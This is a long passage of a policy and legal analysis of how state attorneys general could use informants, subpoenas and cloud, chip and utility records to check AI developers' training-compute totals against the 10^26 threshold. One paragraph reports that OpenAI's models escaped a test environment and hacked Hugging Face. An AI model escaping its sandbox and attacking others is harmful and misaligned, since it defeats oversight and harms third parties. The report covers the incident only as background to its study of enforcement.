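An informant might give a more useful tip by naming a training run, reporting that it used 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days starting in March, and identifying the database where the cluster team keeps the scheduler's records. At their 16-bit peak, those chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the run crossed the threshold if utilization was above about 33%. That is plausible for a large run but not certain, so the tip is a good reason to investigate but not proof. If the informant also remembers that the team's dashboard showed 40% utilization, the total comes to 1.2 × 10^26, but the investigator would still need to know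 which peak speed the dashboard used to calculate that percentage.

The internal code names that engineers give training runs are as important as any figures an informant can provide. If the state demands records about "the training of your latest model", the developer can dispute what that means. With the code name, the state can ask for that run's configuration file, job records and budget approval. An informant should also mention earlier runs that supplied the starting weights, and any reinforcement learning done under a different name, because a developer that left these out of its total may also have filed their records separately.

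The investigator should ask how the informant knows each fact. A procurement manager may have signed a reservation for 40,000 chips without knowing whether the company used them for one model or six. The cluster engineer may know that there were six models but not that the company also rented chips elsewhere.

### Checking a tip

The state can test parts of a tip without alerting the developer. If an informant reports that the developer used 40,000 H100s, for example, the site they name should have at least about 55 megawatts of capacity, based on Epoch AI's power figures. The dates in the tip should fit the model's release date, and a cloud provider's securities filings may mention a large rental contract.

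A second employee's account is better evidence than a power permit, and California law can protect the employee who gives it. In *Kolla's*, a nightclub owner fired a bartender who complained that he hadn't paid her for three shifts. The lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 1102.5 protects a report even when the person receiving it already knows of the violation. Justice Liu reasoned that the lower court's rule would also deprive agencies of corroboration, because it would not protect a worker who knew that a colleague had already reported the violation. A finance manager who confirms an engineer's account therefore doesn't lose protection because the engineer reported first.

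Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation. In August 2026, California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests the investigation concerns training compute.

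Protecting the informant's identity is hard when few people know the compute total. If the state demands a spreadsheet that only four people have opened, the developer can guess who reported it. Asking for all planning documents about several runs would hide the source better. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against someone the employer merely believes made a report, so a developer that retaliates against the wrong person is still liable.

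Confidentiality rules give employees who report some protection. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the general exemption for the attorney general's investigative files should cover reports by other staff. California's Evidence Code also lets the state refuse to identify a confidential informant in court when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. But the attorney general may share a covered employee's report with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. So few developers are near the threshold that even an aggregated entry about a disputed compute total could identify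 the company.

### Privileged documents and hearsay

If an informant offers a memo from the company's lawyers on whether the company has crossed the threshold, the state should not read it, however tempting. Communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice are privileged, and California courts have disqualified lawyers who used an opponent's privileged papers. An attorney general's office that suspects it has received such a memo should give it to a lawyer outside the case team.

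Facts do not become privileged merely because someone told them to a lawyer. If a privileged memo gives a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, the state can still get that number from the engineer who calculated it or from the logs. Investigators should tell informants at the start of the first conversation not to pass on legal advice.

An attorney general's office can act on secondhand information when deciding what to investigate. At trial, the hearsay rule generally bars the state from using an employee's tip to prove the compute total, because the tip is a statement made out of court. An engineer who watched the training run can testify about what she saw. If she only heard the number from a colleague, her testimony may be admissible in New York but not in California. California generally admits an employee's statement against the company only if the employee had authority to speak for it.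 Since the end of 2021, New York has also admitted employees' statements about matters within the scope of their jobs, so the colleague's remark would be admissible there if he worked on the run.

An anonymous informant can't testify, but the state can use the informant's tip to decide which records to demand. It then has to prove its case from those records.

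## Compelling the developer to hand over its records

The attorneys general of California and New York can use investigative subpoenas to demand documents or testimony from a developer before filing a lawsuit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a special power to demand compute records, so each office would use the general subpoena power it already relies on in consumer and antitrust cases.

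### California's subpoena power

Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the head of any state department investigate subjects within the department's jurisdiction and issue subpoenas for that purpose. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice and is the only official who can sue for SB 53's penalties, so a suspected violation of SB 53 should fall within that department's jurisdiction.

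A developer could object that SB 53 never mentions subpoenas. *Gone Fishing?* (Calero, 2020), a guide for California's public lawyers, describes a case that answers this objection. The state's tax board wanted to subpoena records about a lobbyist's compliance with the Political Reform Act, which let the board audit lobbyists but gave it no subpoena power. An appeals court ruled for the board because the act had expanded the subjects the board could investigate, and the Government Code provided the power to subpoena records on those subjects.

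The leading case on the limits of the power is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The attorney general had subpoenaed Rocklite Products, a maker of concrete blocks, in an antitrust investigation of its industry. The court held that the state did not need to file charges or open a formal hearing first. It compared the power to a grand jury's and, quoting the US Supreme Court, accepted that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. To satisfy the constitutional limit on searches, the agency need only have authority to make the inquiry, and its demand must not be too indefinite and must seek reasonably relevant information. In a 1966 case about doctors' licenses, the California Supreme Court cited *Brovelli* as an example of how liberally courts had construed these powers.

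A subpoena for compute records should pass this test if the state drafts it carefully. A demand for "all documents about training" might be too indefinite, but a demand for the scheduler's records of one named run would not be. The developer also can't refuse by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination, because *Brovelli* confirms that corporations don't have one.

Rocklite still won, because the state had not served its papers properly. It had handed the subpoena to a sales manager and left a later court order with an office manager, without the notice that California law required for serving a corporation. The trial judge had fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. The Supreme Court annulled that order more than eight months after the state issued the subpoena. An attorney general can avoid this delay by serving the agent that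 the developer has registered to receive legal papers.

### New York's subpoena power

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek a court order against anyone who commits repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. It also lets the attorney general issue subpoenas and take testimony before seeking that order. "Persistent" includes continuing an illegal act, so the state could argue that going months without a required safety framework meets the standard by itself.

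Nobody can violate the RAISE Act before 1 January 2027, so a developer could challenge an earlier subpoena that relied only on that act. A subpoena served after that date could still demand records from 2025 or 2026, because compute used before the act took effect arguably counts toward a model's total.

The test for these subpoenas comes from *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams*, a 1988 decision by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, in a case about an antitrust investigation. The documents sought need only be reasonably related to the subject under investigation and to the public purpose of the inquiry. A judge should quash (cancel) the subpoena only if it obviously can't uncover anything legitimate or the documents are "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry".

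New York requires slightly more than California to start an investigation. In *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973), the Court of Appeals required some factual basis for an agency's investigation, whereas the California test allows an agency to investigate merely to assure itself that the law is not being broken. In a compute case, New York's attorney general could file an affidavit showing that the developer sells a large general-purpose model, earns more than $500 million a year and has published no framework. An outside estimate of training compute whose range includes 10^26 operations would strengthen the affidavit, which should not need to name an informant.

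### Whether the state must first prove that the act covers the developer

A developer will probably argue that it is below the threshold, so the act doesn't apply to it and the attorney general has no right to its records. Courts have rejected this kind of argument in other fields. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher argued that a court had to decide whether federal wage law covered it before enforcing the Labor Department's subpoenas. The US Supreme Court enforced them and held, as Calero explains, that an agency may investigate whether a law covers a company as well as whether the company has broken it. *Brovelli* relied on that decision, so a California judge would probably follow it.

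A narrow exception applies where the agency's jurisdiction is "plainly lacking", a phrase from the Ninth Circuit. According to Calero, a company can't use the exception to raise a factual dispute about coverage. Whether a training run took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26 is clearly a factual dispute. The exception might protect a company that builds products on other companies' models and has never trained a large one. In New York, the *Anheuser-Busch* test should lead to the same result, since compute records are relevant to whether the act covers the developer.

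This is hard on a developer that is below the threshold, because it may spend months and a lot of money proving that it owes no duties. But if a state had to prove the compute total before it could demand the records, a developer could avoid the act by keeping the total secret.

A developer might also argue that federal law displaces the state's act. In *Younger v. Jensen* (1980), a company argued that federal regulation of natural gas preempted an investigation by California's attorney general. The state's Supreme Court enforced the subpoena, noting that the attorney general could use the results to cooperate with federal authorities or recommend new legislation. A developer that fought a subpoena by citing a law like the FRONTIER Act would therefore probably be raising preemption too early.

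### From preservation letter to testimony

The attorney general would normally start with a letter asking the developer to preserve its records. The letter has no special legal force, but a company that reasonably anticipates an investigation may already have a duty to keep documents, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Receiving the letter would make it hard for the developer to deny that it anticipated an investigation.

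The letter should tell the developer to turn off automatic deletion. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes its measurements after 15 days by default, so detailed utilization data could disappear before a subpoena arrives. According to the National Law Review, the five-year retention requirement in New York's act covers only information that developers redact from the documents they publish. Those documents would not normally include cluster logs.

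The subpoena should name the training run, by its internal code name if the state knows it, and define training compute in the statute's own words. In California, the attorney general can add interrogatories, or written questions, asking the developer to state its compute total for each model and list what it left out of that total. New York's Section 63(12) doesn't mention interrogatories, so the attorney general there would put the same questions to a witness.

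The developer will then try to narrow the demand, sometimes with good reason. One utilization reading per second from each of 50,000 chips over 30 days produces about 130 billion readings. Hourly averages would reduce that to 36 million and serve the state nearly as well.

The state can also ask for the most decisive records first. For the hypothetical developer that left out its reinforcement learning, the state could start by demanding a sworn figure for the tokens that the model both generated and trained on. A figure well above 23 trillion would put the developer over the threshold. If the figure were lower, the state would next ask how much generated text the developer discarded.

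Negotiation can't go on indefinitely, because California has a general one-year limit on suits for penalties owed to the state, and it probably applies to SB 53. The attorney general could argue that a missing framework is a continuing violation, but a tolling agreement signed by the developer would be safer, since it pauses the one-year period while the two sides negotiate.

If the talks fail, the attorney general has to go to court, because neither office can enforce its own subpoena. In California the attorney general petitions the superior court, which orders the developer to explain why it hasn't complied. If the judge then orders the developer to produce the records, refusing again is contempt of court. The developer can appeal the order, which could delay the case for months.

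In New York, a developer that objects to a subpoena must ask the attorney general to withdraw or narrow it before asking a court to quash it. The attorney general can ask the court to compel compliance. A developer that ignores the subpoena risks little at first, because a judge who orders compliance can add costs of no more than $50, but defying the judge's order is much more serious.

Both offices can take sworn testimony before suing. According to a footnote in *Brovelli*, California's attorney general can address a subpoena to the corporation without naming an officer, which helps if the state doesn't know who calculated the total. The most useful witness is probably the engineer who kept the compute spreadsheet. The state should ask what the scheduler's job labels meant, which peak speed the utilization dashboard used, and when anyone first compared the total with 10^26.

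### California's subpoena to OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The subpoena concerned cybersecurity, not training compute, but it shows how the subpoena power works against a large AI developer.

Accounts differ on when the subpoena was announced, so the date of service is uncertain. The California Attorney General's office posted its announcement late on Wednesday 30 September and wrote that it had served the subpoena "yesterday", which points to 29 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also dates Bonta's statement to Wednesday. But Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, reports that he revealed the subpoena on Thursday. If the office wrote the announcement for release on Thursday, "yesterday" meant 30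 September.

The same explanation would resolve a second discrepancy. According to the announcement, Bonta had made the formal investigation public "last month", which would be August if the office wrote the announcement in September. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigation began in September, so 30 September is the more likely date of service.

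The investigation began with a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the California Attorney General's office, the subpoena is part of a wider inquiry that also covers other security incidents at OpenAI and the risks its models pose. The office's announcement does not list the documents or questions in the subpoena.

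An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to giving the office information about the incident. But when the state later sued OpenAI over the attack, Bonta's office complained that the company had not answered "detailed questions" about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The office said it therefore didn't know the full scope of the problem. The article doesn't report whether the subpoena included those questions, or whether the state had asked a judge to enforce it.

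A developer can therefore promise cooperation in public and still fail to give the state the answers it wants. In the OpenAI case, the state could sue without those answers because OpenAI had already described the Hugging Face attack publicly. In a compute case, the missing answers might be the only good evidence of a violation, so the attorney general would have more reason to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

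### Which records to demand

A subpoena about training compute should cover at least these records. The last column gives the point the developer's lawyers are most likely to challenge.

| Record to demand | What it would prove | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs, with start and end times, chips assigned and project labels | How many GPU-hours each stage used, including stages run under other project names | Labels may be wrong, and an assigned chip may have been idle |
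| Configuration files for every training stage | The model's active parameters, the number format, and whether the software used recomputation | Engineers may have changed settings during the run |
| Token counts from the training software and from the servers that generated text | The operations in each stage, including discarded attempts | The two systems may count the same tokens twice |
| An index of checkpoints, with dates, step numbers and the dimensions of the weights | The model's size, how far the run went, and whether it started from an earlier model | The developer may have deleted most intermediate checkpoints |
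| Utilization dashboards, with the formula behind each figure | The share of peak speed that the chips achieved | The formula may use the wrong peak speed or model size |
| Training budgets, chip reservations and requests for approval | How much compute the developer intended to use | The developer may have changed its plans |
| Board papers and minutes on the training run | Who approved the planned size, and whether it changed after SB 53 passed | They may give only rounded figures |
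| Compute figures given to the EU's AI Office, with the calculations | The developer's own estimate, prepared for a regulator | The EU counts different computation |
| Any internal memorandum on whether the acts apply | What the developer left out of its total, and why | It may be privileged |

The state should seek the scheduler logs and token counts first, because it can check one against the other. Board papers seldom prove how many operations the chips performed, but they could be the best evidence that the developer planned to cross the threshold. That plan matters if the training run is unfinished or was stopped early.

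The compute figures a developer prepares for the EU could save the state a good deal of work. A developer near 10^26 operations is at about ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it offers the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used and the training time. The EU act's duty to protect confidential information falls on the officials who receive it, so it gives a developer little reason to withhold its own copy from an American state.

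The state still has to adjust the figure before using it. Suppose a developer told the AI Office that a model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer could claim that the total was below California's threshold only if it identified at least 3 × 10^25 operations that the EU counts and SB 53 does not. Those operations would most likely have gone into generating private synthetic data. If the synthetic data took only 10^25 operations, the developer would have to identify at least another 2 × 10^25 or admit that it crossed the threshold. A figure below 10^26 proves less, because the EU rules leave out recomputation and the training of reward models, which the state acts may include.

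The National Law Review advises developers to write an internal "coverage memorandum" recording their computing assumptions, affiliates' revenue and connections to New York. If a developer follows this advice, the memorandum would be the most convenient document for an attorney general, because it would explain in one place why the developer thinks the act doesn't apply.

### Privileged documents

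A lawyer will often have written that memorandum, in which case attorney-client privilege probably protects it. But the privilege doesn't cover records that existed before anyone consulted a lawyer, so a developer can't make its scheduler logs privileged by attaching them to an email to its general counsel.

A spreadsheet that an engineer prepared at a lawyer's request is harder to classify. California courts ask what the document's dominant purpose was, and New York courts ask whether a communication is predominantly legal in character. If the developer also used the spreadsheet to reserve chips or to prepare its EU documentation, the state has a good argument that it is an ordinary business record. If the engineer created it only so that a lawyer could advise on SB 53, the state will probably have to recalculate the total from the underlying records.

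The subpoena should ask for a privilege log, which lists each document the developer withholds, with its date, author, recipients and general subject. The state can also use the log to find witnesses. If it lists a "10^26 analysis" that two cluster engineers sent to the company's lawyers a month before the model's release, the state can ask those engineers how many chips the run used, but not what they told the lawyers.

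The privilege log matters more in California than in New York. A California judge generally can't order a company to show the court a document so that the judge can decide whether attorney-client privilege covers it. New York judges often read disputed documents in private. In California, the state would have to challenge a weak privilege claim using the log and testimony about how the document was created.

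If the developer reveals its lawyers' advice to argue for a smaller penalty, it usually gives up attorney-client privilege for other communications on the same subject, including any earlier memo that reached the opposite conclusion.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Chip counts and training methods may be trade secrets, but the state can usually still obtain them, with limits on who else may see them. California's Evidence Code lets an owner withhold a trade secret only if doing so will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". A state that can't calculate the compute total without the records should be able to overcome this privilege, particularly if it agrees to keep the records confidential.

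Section 11183 of California's Government Code makes it a crime for an officer to divulge confidential business information obtained by subpoena, with exceptions such as testimony in court. A developer that wants more detailed protection can sign a confidentiality agreement with the state before a lawsuit, or ask a judge for a protective order during one. Either could name the people allowed to see the records, or require the state's expert to read the most sensitive ones on a computer at the developer's office.

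The state can make these negotiations easier by not asking for the model's weights or the text of the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It doesn't need them, because it can calculate the model's size from the dimensions of the weights, and the number of training tokens matters more than their content. If the attorney general's office doesn't hold the weights, it also won't become a target for anyone trying to steal them.

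### Challenges in federal court

A developer might challenge a subpoena in federal court instead of waiting for a state judge to enforce it. The US Supreme Court made this easier on 29 April 2026 in a case about First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the group in 2023 for information about its donors, among other things. The state suspected that the group had misled donors and clients into thinking it offered services such as abortion, according to Courthouse News' *Justices give crisis pregnancy center leg up against New Jersey*.

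New Jersey argued that its subpoenas have no effect until a state court orders compliance, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice had already suffered an injury that it could take to federal court. The justices reasoned that the subpoena alone would deter people from donating, and so burdened the group's First Amendment right to freedom of association (Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). First Choice could therefore pursue its claim under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights (Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*). The Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court for further proceedings (U.S. Supreme Court, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026).

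Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* stresses that the ruling decides who can get into federal court, not whether a subpoena is valid. A company still has to show that the demand causes it concrete harm, is too broad or is poorly tailored. King & Spalding's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a potentially powerful new tool, especially against demands that burden speech or association.

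A demand for token counts and scheduler logs doesn't obviously do either. The developer would have to rely on another constitutional right, such as the protection against unreasonable searches. The test for that right in *Brovelli* comes from US Supreme Court cases, so the argument should fare no better in federal court. A claim that the attorney general was punishing the developer for criticizing state AI policy might have a better chance, but only with evidence of that motive.

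An overly broad demand could strengthen a federal case against the state. A demand for every board paper that mentions SB 53 might cover the developer's lobbying plans and its messages to trade groups, which are closer to the donor information in First Choice. The attorney general should limit the demand to papers about the size, cost and approval of training runs.

Even a weak federal suit can cause delay. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to raise constitutional objections immediately and to negotiate the scope of the subpoena, so the state should expect a developer to cite *First Choice* in its first reply. If the state has already asked its own court to enforce the subpoena, a federal judge may decline to intervene, so the attorney general has a reason to keep negotiations short.

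### Expert staff in the two offices

An attorney general who obtains the records may receive millions of lines of cluster data and will need someone in the office who can read them. Both offices have been adding staff for AI cases, but neither has announced hiring anyone who has run a large training cluster.

The California attorney general's office announced in 2025 that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

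The governor's budget for 2026-27 proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice to implement SB 53, with $2.1 million a year afterward. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which gives these figures, left the request open. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the governor's request for four positions to enforce a separate AI transparency law. If the legislature funded the SB 53 positions in full, they would cost more in a year than the maximum penalty for two violations. Some of those employees would also do other work under the act, such as handling whistleblower reports.

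New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring attorneys in late November.

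For a first compute case, either office would probably have to hire an outside expert. The expert should join before the office drafts the subpoena, because a lawyer working alone might ask for "utilization data" and receive a dashboard percentage without the formula used to calculate it.

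## Obtaining records from cloud providers, chip sellers and utilities

A developer that trains a large model leaves records with other companies. It may have rented chips from a cloud provider, or it may have bought them from a manufacturer, leased space to house them and bought electricity from a utility. These companies keep records to bill their customers. An attorney general can use the records to check what the developer says about its training, or to begin investigating while the developer is still contesting its own subpoena. The companies are usually disinterested witnesses, though some cloud providers have invested in the developers they serve.

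*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers, like banks, should have to know their customers and keep records that governments can obtain. It also proposes that providers check what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives providers that role. But most of the records already exist, and an investigative subpoena can go to a witness as well as a suspect.

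### What each company's records can prove

| Company | Records | What they can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Contracts, reservations, invoices, usage logs | How many chips the developer had, of which model, and when | What the chips were doing |
| Chip or server seller | Orders, delivery notes, serial numbers, warranty claims | How many chips the developer had bought by a given date | Whether it also rented chips |
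| Data-centre landlord | Lease, power allowance, installation dates | Where and when the developer could run its own chips | How many chips it installed |
| Utility | Meter readings, applications for service | How much power the site drew, and when | Which tenant or job used the power |

The cloud provider's records are the most useful. *Governing Through the Cloud* drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews to work out what they collect. All of them record the hardware each customer requests and the hours it uses, which customers can hardly falsify. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their clusters running, and some record how busy each chip is. They can't ordinarily see a customer's code, data or training settings. A provider can therefore supply the number of chips and hours for the hardware formula, and sometimes the utilization, but not the number of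 parameters and tokens for the model formula.

An invoice may overstate use. A customer that reserves chips for months usually pays for every hour, whether or not the chips are running, so the bill shows the maximum possible use. Bills for on-demand rental, which providers meter by the hour or second, track actual use more closely.

The contract and related emails can also be evidence of intent. Suppose a developer reserves 50,000 H100s for 90 days and tells the provider's sales team by email that it needs them for one training run. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The emails might help prove that the developer intended to cross the threshold, even if it stopped the run early.

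If the developer owns its hardware, the chip seller's delivery records can help limit the estimate of training compute, because a run can't use chips that haven't arrived. If a developer's only 10,000 H100s arrived on 1 September and it released the model on 15 December, it had at most about 25 million GPU-hours. To reach 10^26 operations, it would have had to use 8-bit numbers and average 56% utilization, which is well above the measured figures for real training runs. Chip designers often sell through server makers, so the state may have to request the records from one of them. An expert should also be careful with peak speeds in sales documents, because NVIDIA often assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications, which doubles the figure.

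Some developers rent data-centre space and power and install their own chips, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord may not know what equipment the developer has installed, but the lease normally limits how much power the developer can draw. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a 10-megawatt lease supports about 7,100 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would need more than a year to reach the threshold, so a developer that trained for six months and had no other computing power probably stayed below it.

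Electricity readings are weaker evidence of the total. At the same 1.4 kilowatts, 70 million GPU-hours would take about 98 gigawatt-hours, but power use isn't proportional to the number of operations, and a chip waiting for data still draws power. A meter also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The conversion from power to computing capacity also changes with each generation of chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power at the end of 2024, and about 1.1 a year later. An expert who used the older ratio would underestimate the newer fleet's capacity by about 28%.

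Meter readings are better for checking dates. If a developer claims that its cluster was idle in March while engineers repaired the network, but the meter recorded nearly full power all month, the readings are evidence against the claim. Before relying on them, the state should find out whether the site has other tenants and whether it generates some of its own power, which wouldn't pass through the utility's meter.

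### Converting GPU-hours into operations

An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at its 16-bit peak. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives the minimum number of GPU-hours, and dividing that minimum by the utilization rate gives a realistic number.

| Average speed of the H100s | GPU-hours needed for 10^26 operations | Days on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit speed | 14 million | 11.7 |
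| Full 16-bit speed | 28 million | 23.4 |
| 40% of 16-bit speed | 70 million | 58.5 |
| 25% of 16-bit speed | 112 million | 93.6 |
| 11% of 16-bit speed | 255 million | 213 |

A low enough total of GPU-hours can rule out a crossing, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. A developer that used only 12 million H100-hours in total can't have trained a model above the threshold. At 20 million, only a run with 8-bit numbers could have crossed, and it would have needed 70% utilization, so a crossing is very unlikely but possible. These limits apply only to H100s. Newer chips perform more operations in an hour, and some also support 4-bit numbers, so the state needs to know the chip model before it rules anything out.

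A large number of GPU-hours doesn't prove that a developer crossed the threshold. The hypothetical developer that left out its reinforcement learning would have cloud invoices for 108 million GPU-hours across both stages, nearly four times the 16-bit minimum. But it crossed the threshold only if its chips averaged more than 26% utilization, and the invoices don't include utilization figures.

A developer might cite a footnote in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That is about 130 million GPU-hours, far more than the calculation above requires. At 34% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. The footnote is a rough illustration, and the state's expert should be ready to explain why it isn't a minimum.

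### Separating the training run from other work

A developer may use the same chips to train a model one month, run experiments the next and then serve its users. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore treats a cloud customer's total compute as only an upper limit on the compute used for any single job. For a large developer, that limit is too high to be very useful.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on inference, which means running models for customers. At the typical price of $2 per H100-hour, $7 billion would buy 3.5 billion GPU-hours, enough for 50 runs of 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. But only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the research budget paid for other work,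 including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Of these, synthetic data is the most likely to count toward a released model's total.

These figures are rough because the totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents also spread $1 billion of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. A state also shouldn't apply OpenAI's proportions to another company. Using press reports on Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Inference was about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending that year, compared with less than 30% of OpenAI's in 2024.

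Even if the state can link a cluster to one model, knowing how many chips it had and how long they were used doesn't establish the model's total training compute. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges multiply to 86 million GPU-hours, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. But Epoch's separate estimate of the model's training compute is only 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Both estimates can be right only if the chips averaged 21% utilization or less over the period. The chips may have run that slowly or spent part of the time on other work, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

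Company-wide totals become weaker evidence as developers grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. The 2024 fleet could supply 70 million GPU-hours in under eight days, and the 2025 fleet could do so in under two. These totals are therefore most useful against a developer with barely enough chips to cross the threshold.

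To narrow down the total, the state should ask the provider for usage by account and by cluster, because large developers often keep separate accounts for research and for serving customers. The provider's network map also helps, because chips can't easily work on the same pretraining run without a fast connection between them. If a developer rented 60,000 chips in six clusters connected only by ordinary internet links, a single pretraining run probably used no more than one cluster at a time.

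### What a provider can tell about a customer's workload

A cloud provider may be able to tell, without seeing the customer's code, that chips were training a model. In pretraining, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. By contrast, the load from running a finished model for users usually rises and falls during the day. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that classifiers, programs that sort workloads by such signs, had reached about 95% accuracy in research settings. It warns that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator.

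Newer tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from routine chip readings on single machines of up to eight chips. A training run near the threshold uses thousands of such machines at once, so an expert would have to show that the method still works at that scale. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the number format does not reliably distinguish training from inference, because developers can use low-precision numbers for both.

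Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to recognise. Chips that generate a model's attempts do much the same work as chips that answer customers, and they may outnumber the chips that adjust the weights by four to one. A classifier could therefore label most of the cluster as serving customers, although the operations used in generating those attempts probably count toward the threshold. It also can't distinguish training the disputed model from running a hundred small experiments. The provider's data can contradict a developer's claim that it wasn't training anything, but the state still needs the developer's job records to link the work to a model.

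A developer below the threshold could use the same records in its defence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer accounts for every workload in its data centres and shows that together they use all the capacity, leaving none for a run above the threshold. The proposed method relies on chips that would certify each workload automatically. Without such chips, a developer could do this less rigorously by reconciling its job records with its providers' invoices.

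Suppose the invoices total 400 million H100-hours for the year. The developer attributes 250 million to customers, 80 million to experiments and 25 million to the disputed model, and shows that chips were idle for another 5 million. That leaves 40 million unexplained. If all of those hours went to the disputed model, the model used 65 million in total and crossed the threshold only if utilization was above 43%. This doesn't quite prove the developer's case, but it gives the state a good reason to look elsewhere. If 150 million hours were unexplained, the accounting would hurt the developer more than it helped.

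### Training spread across several companies or countries

If a state finds too few GPU-hours at one provider to reach the threshold, it can't rule out a crossing until it knows that the developer used no other providers. Suppose a developer uses 25 million H100-hours at each of four providers. No single provider could have supplied 10^26 operations, even at full 16-bit speed, but the four together would supply 1.4 × 10^26 at 40% utilization.

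*Governing Through the Cloud* compares deliberately splitting a training run between providers to "structuring", in which a bank customer breaks up a large transaction to stay below a reporting limit. A developer could train for a month with one provider, copy the weights to a second and continue there. The paper suggests that providers record how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it used in total, because a customer with 50,000 chips for two weeks deserves attention even if the total is small. A developer may have innocent reasons to use several providers, such as a shortage of chips.

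Data transfer records can help link parts of a training run that were split across providers. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and sometimes bill for it. A saved copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and several times that if it includes everything the software needs to resume training. A transfer of that size out of one provider on the day another provider's cluster starts up would be good evidence that the second cluster continued the first one's run. The transfer could also be a backup, so the state would want the file names or an engineer's testimony.

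Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because the servers that generate attempts only occasionally need a fresh copy of the weights. The state should therefore also ask for records from providers that appear to have handled only inference.

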